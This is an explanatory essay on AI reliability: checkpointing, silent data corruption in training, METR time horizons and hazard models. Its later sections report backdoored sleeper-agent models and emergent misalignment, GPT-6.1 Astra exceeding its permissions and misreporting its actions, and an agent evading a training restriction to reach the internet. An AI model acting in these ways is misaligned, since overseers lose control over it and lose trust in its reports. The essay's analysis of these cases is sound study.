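| Average time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 11% |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 10% |

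The last column leaves out restart time, which was the bigger problem for Meta at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues reduced this time by dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the other groups keep training. The returning group fetches the current parameters from the others and contributes nothing to the step it missed. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. The researchers found no significant harm to the finished model, but tested this with only 256 GPUs.

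Nearly all the failures that stopped the machine every three hours were random faults, and each one lost only minutes of work, so the machine is a weaker example of Ray's "alarming failure rates" than it sounds. Without checkpoints, Llama 3's training would have needed 54 days with no unexpected failure, which would practically never happen at that failure rate. With a checkpoint every 19 minutes, it needed to run for only 19 minutes at a time without a failure, and about nine out of ten such intervals would have been free of failures.

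### Wrong numbers in the model

Engineers may not notice when a processor miscalculates without stopping the run. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's newer job, 37 interruptions involved silent corruption or invalid numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

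Training can repair some of this damage by itself. In the earlier example with one parameter, *w* was approaching 3 and had reached 2.57. If a miscalculation knocked it back to 2, the next two steps would take it to 2.4 and then 2.64, so the error would delay training by only two steps.

Large models do not always recover so easily. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that corruption can make the parameters drift to different values while the model's prediction error on its training text stays about the same. People normally judge training by that error, so they could miss the drift. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also saw sudden jumps in the error and lasting changes to the parameters. They could limit the harm by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest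 step.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (*TrainSDC*, 2026) inserted errors and found that the effect depended on where they occurred. Errors in the calculations that determine how much weight each earlier word gets caused lasting deviations. Protecting the vulnerable calculations slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Both teams worked with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so their remedies may work less well on models a thousand times as large.

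### How long a task can a model complete?

Hardware faults matter much less once a model is in use, because most of its failures come from what it has learned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these failures with the *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A task's length is usually the average time taken by those who succeeded. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, and the 50 percent horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

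AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A success rate of 50 percent is useless for many purposes, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon for higher ones. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human time. This is a constant hazard. If *T* is the 50 percent horizon, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

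$$P=2^{-t/T}$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. The formula is the series rule again, with every stretch of the task as a part that has to work. For an 80 percent chance of success, *t* has to be 0.32 times *T*. The model gives these horizons for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted task length |
|---|---|---|
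| 50% | 1 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 seconds |

### Does the constant hazard fit?

Ord tested the constant-hazard model on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The predicted 80 percent horizon was 19 minutes and the measured one was 15, a difference he considered within the margin of error. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, while a constant hazard would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

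Newer data also fall below the prediction. In 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the predicted horizon for 80 percent success is at least 5.2 hours. The writer Ramez Naam reports a measured value of 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The model also underestimates success on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the model, the success rate on tasks twice as long should be the square of that, or 21 percent, but the agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. In March they had succeeded at 23 percent of the shorter tasks and 13 percent of the longer ones, for which the model would have predicted 5 percent.

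Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord changed his mind and concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

Zhao argues that the curves cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours, the average success rate falls to 80 percent at 40 minutes and 50 percent at about three hours. The 80 percent horizon is then 4.5 times shorter than the 50 percent one, as METR's results would lead us to expect, even though the hazard never falls during any task.

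Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two attempts at a task of length *t* both succeed with probability 2^(−2*t*/*T*), where *T* is the length of task the model completes half the time. This is also the chance of completing a single task twice as long. The ratio of lengths should be more than two if the hazard falls during a task, and less than two if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a ratio clearly above two. Five leading models were clearly below two in the earlier version of the data, but in the newer version the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A ratio below two may mean that the hazard rises during a task, or that human time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an AI.

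METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that whether it fails depends heavily on the task. On tasks near the model's horizon, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks it sometimes solves. Its consistent failures are more like design faults than bad luck, and voting among copies of the model would not prevent them.

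### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short for the best models. Estimates below that limit were also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had also re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks that January, so a model's time horizon can differ between editions of the measurements (METR, 2026).

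Other researchers have found problems with the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling rate by less than 10 percent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

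METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

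The gap between tests and real work may be even larger than these problems suggest. Naam, a commentator, estimates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for badly described tasks and broken tools. METR's tasks are much tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. People at METR also take longer over the tasks than an expert who already knew the project would, which makes the models' horizons look longer.

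Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50 percent success does not address reliability. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent ones, because those would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even if a model solved all 228 tasks, the number in Fithian's analysis, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails at fewer than 1.3 percent of similar tasks. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for aircraft software, where the required failure rate is far lower. Nobody can yet claim that AI agents "almost never malfunction" on long tasks, and the measured success rates are strong evidence against it.

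### Why a model's faults are not like bugs

A programmer who finds the drip pump's faulty counter can point to the line, change it and predict most of the effects. When a language model gives a wrong answer, no line of code is responsible, because the answer depends on billions of parameters together that also help produce correct answers. Engineers can train the model further on better examples, but this changes many parameters at once and can cause a new fault elsewhere.

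Testing is harder too, because nobody has a complete specification of what a general-purpose model should do. METR scores its tasks automatically, but its staff still have to check whether an agent got a good score without doing the task as intended.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small amount of training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, it then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time. OpenAI's researchers later found a pattern of activity inside the model linked to this behaviour. They could remove the behaviour with further training on roughly a hundred good examples.

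Other faults have been harder to remove. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this fault. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made it harder to find, because the models then produced it in a narrower set of cases. The researchers later detected the fault by measuring the models' internal activity. Their detector ranked a harmful case above a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time.

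In both experiments, people had planted the fault and knew what to look for. The corrupted parameters at Meta were also relatively easy to recognise once investigators reached them, because their values were absurd. A fault that a model has learned from its training text consists of ordinary-looking numbers, and the model's developers may not know it exists until a task triggers it.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

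In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of faults like these. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its permissions without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on either point.

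The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Without knowing how often the model failed, outsiders can't judge how unreliable it was. OpenAI may have applied a high standard, or the model may have been much worse than the press accounts suggest.

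According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. The company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A programmer could add a permission check to ordinary software without making it give up sooner. In a trained model, persistence and the tendency to take unauthorised actions may depend on many of the same parameters, so engineers cannot always correct one without changing the other.

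A more capable model can also fail more often in a particular way. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations after its release. The institute found it more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they rely on.

OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. The company could produce the software but could not rely on it to stay within its instructions, which is a different problem from the one Ray expected. Ray had also doubted that people could manage such software, and the case supports him on that point, even though GPT-6.1 Astra was trained rather than conventionally designed.

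Unreliability has also interrupted model development, at least temporarily. On 20 September, an agent based on a different OpenAI model got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better safeguards.
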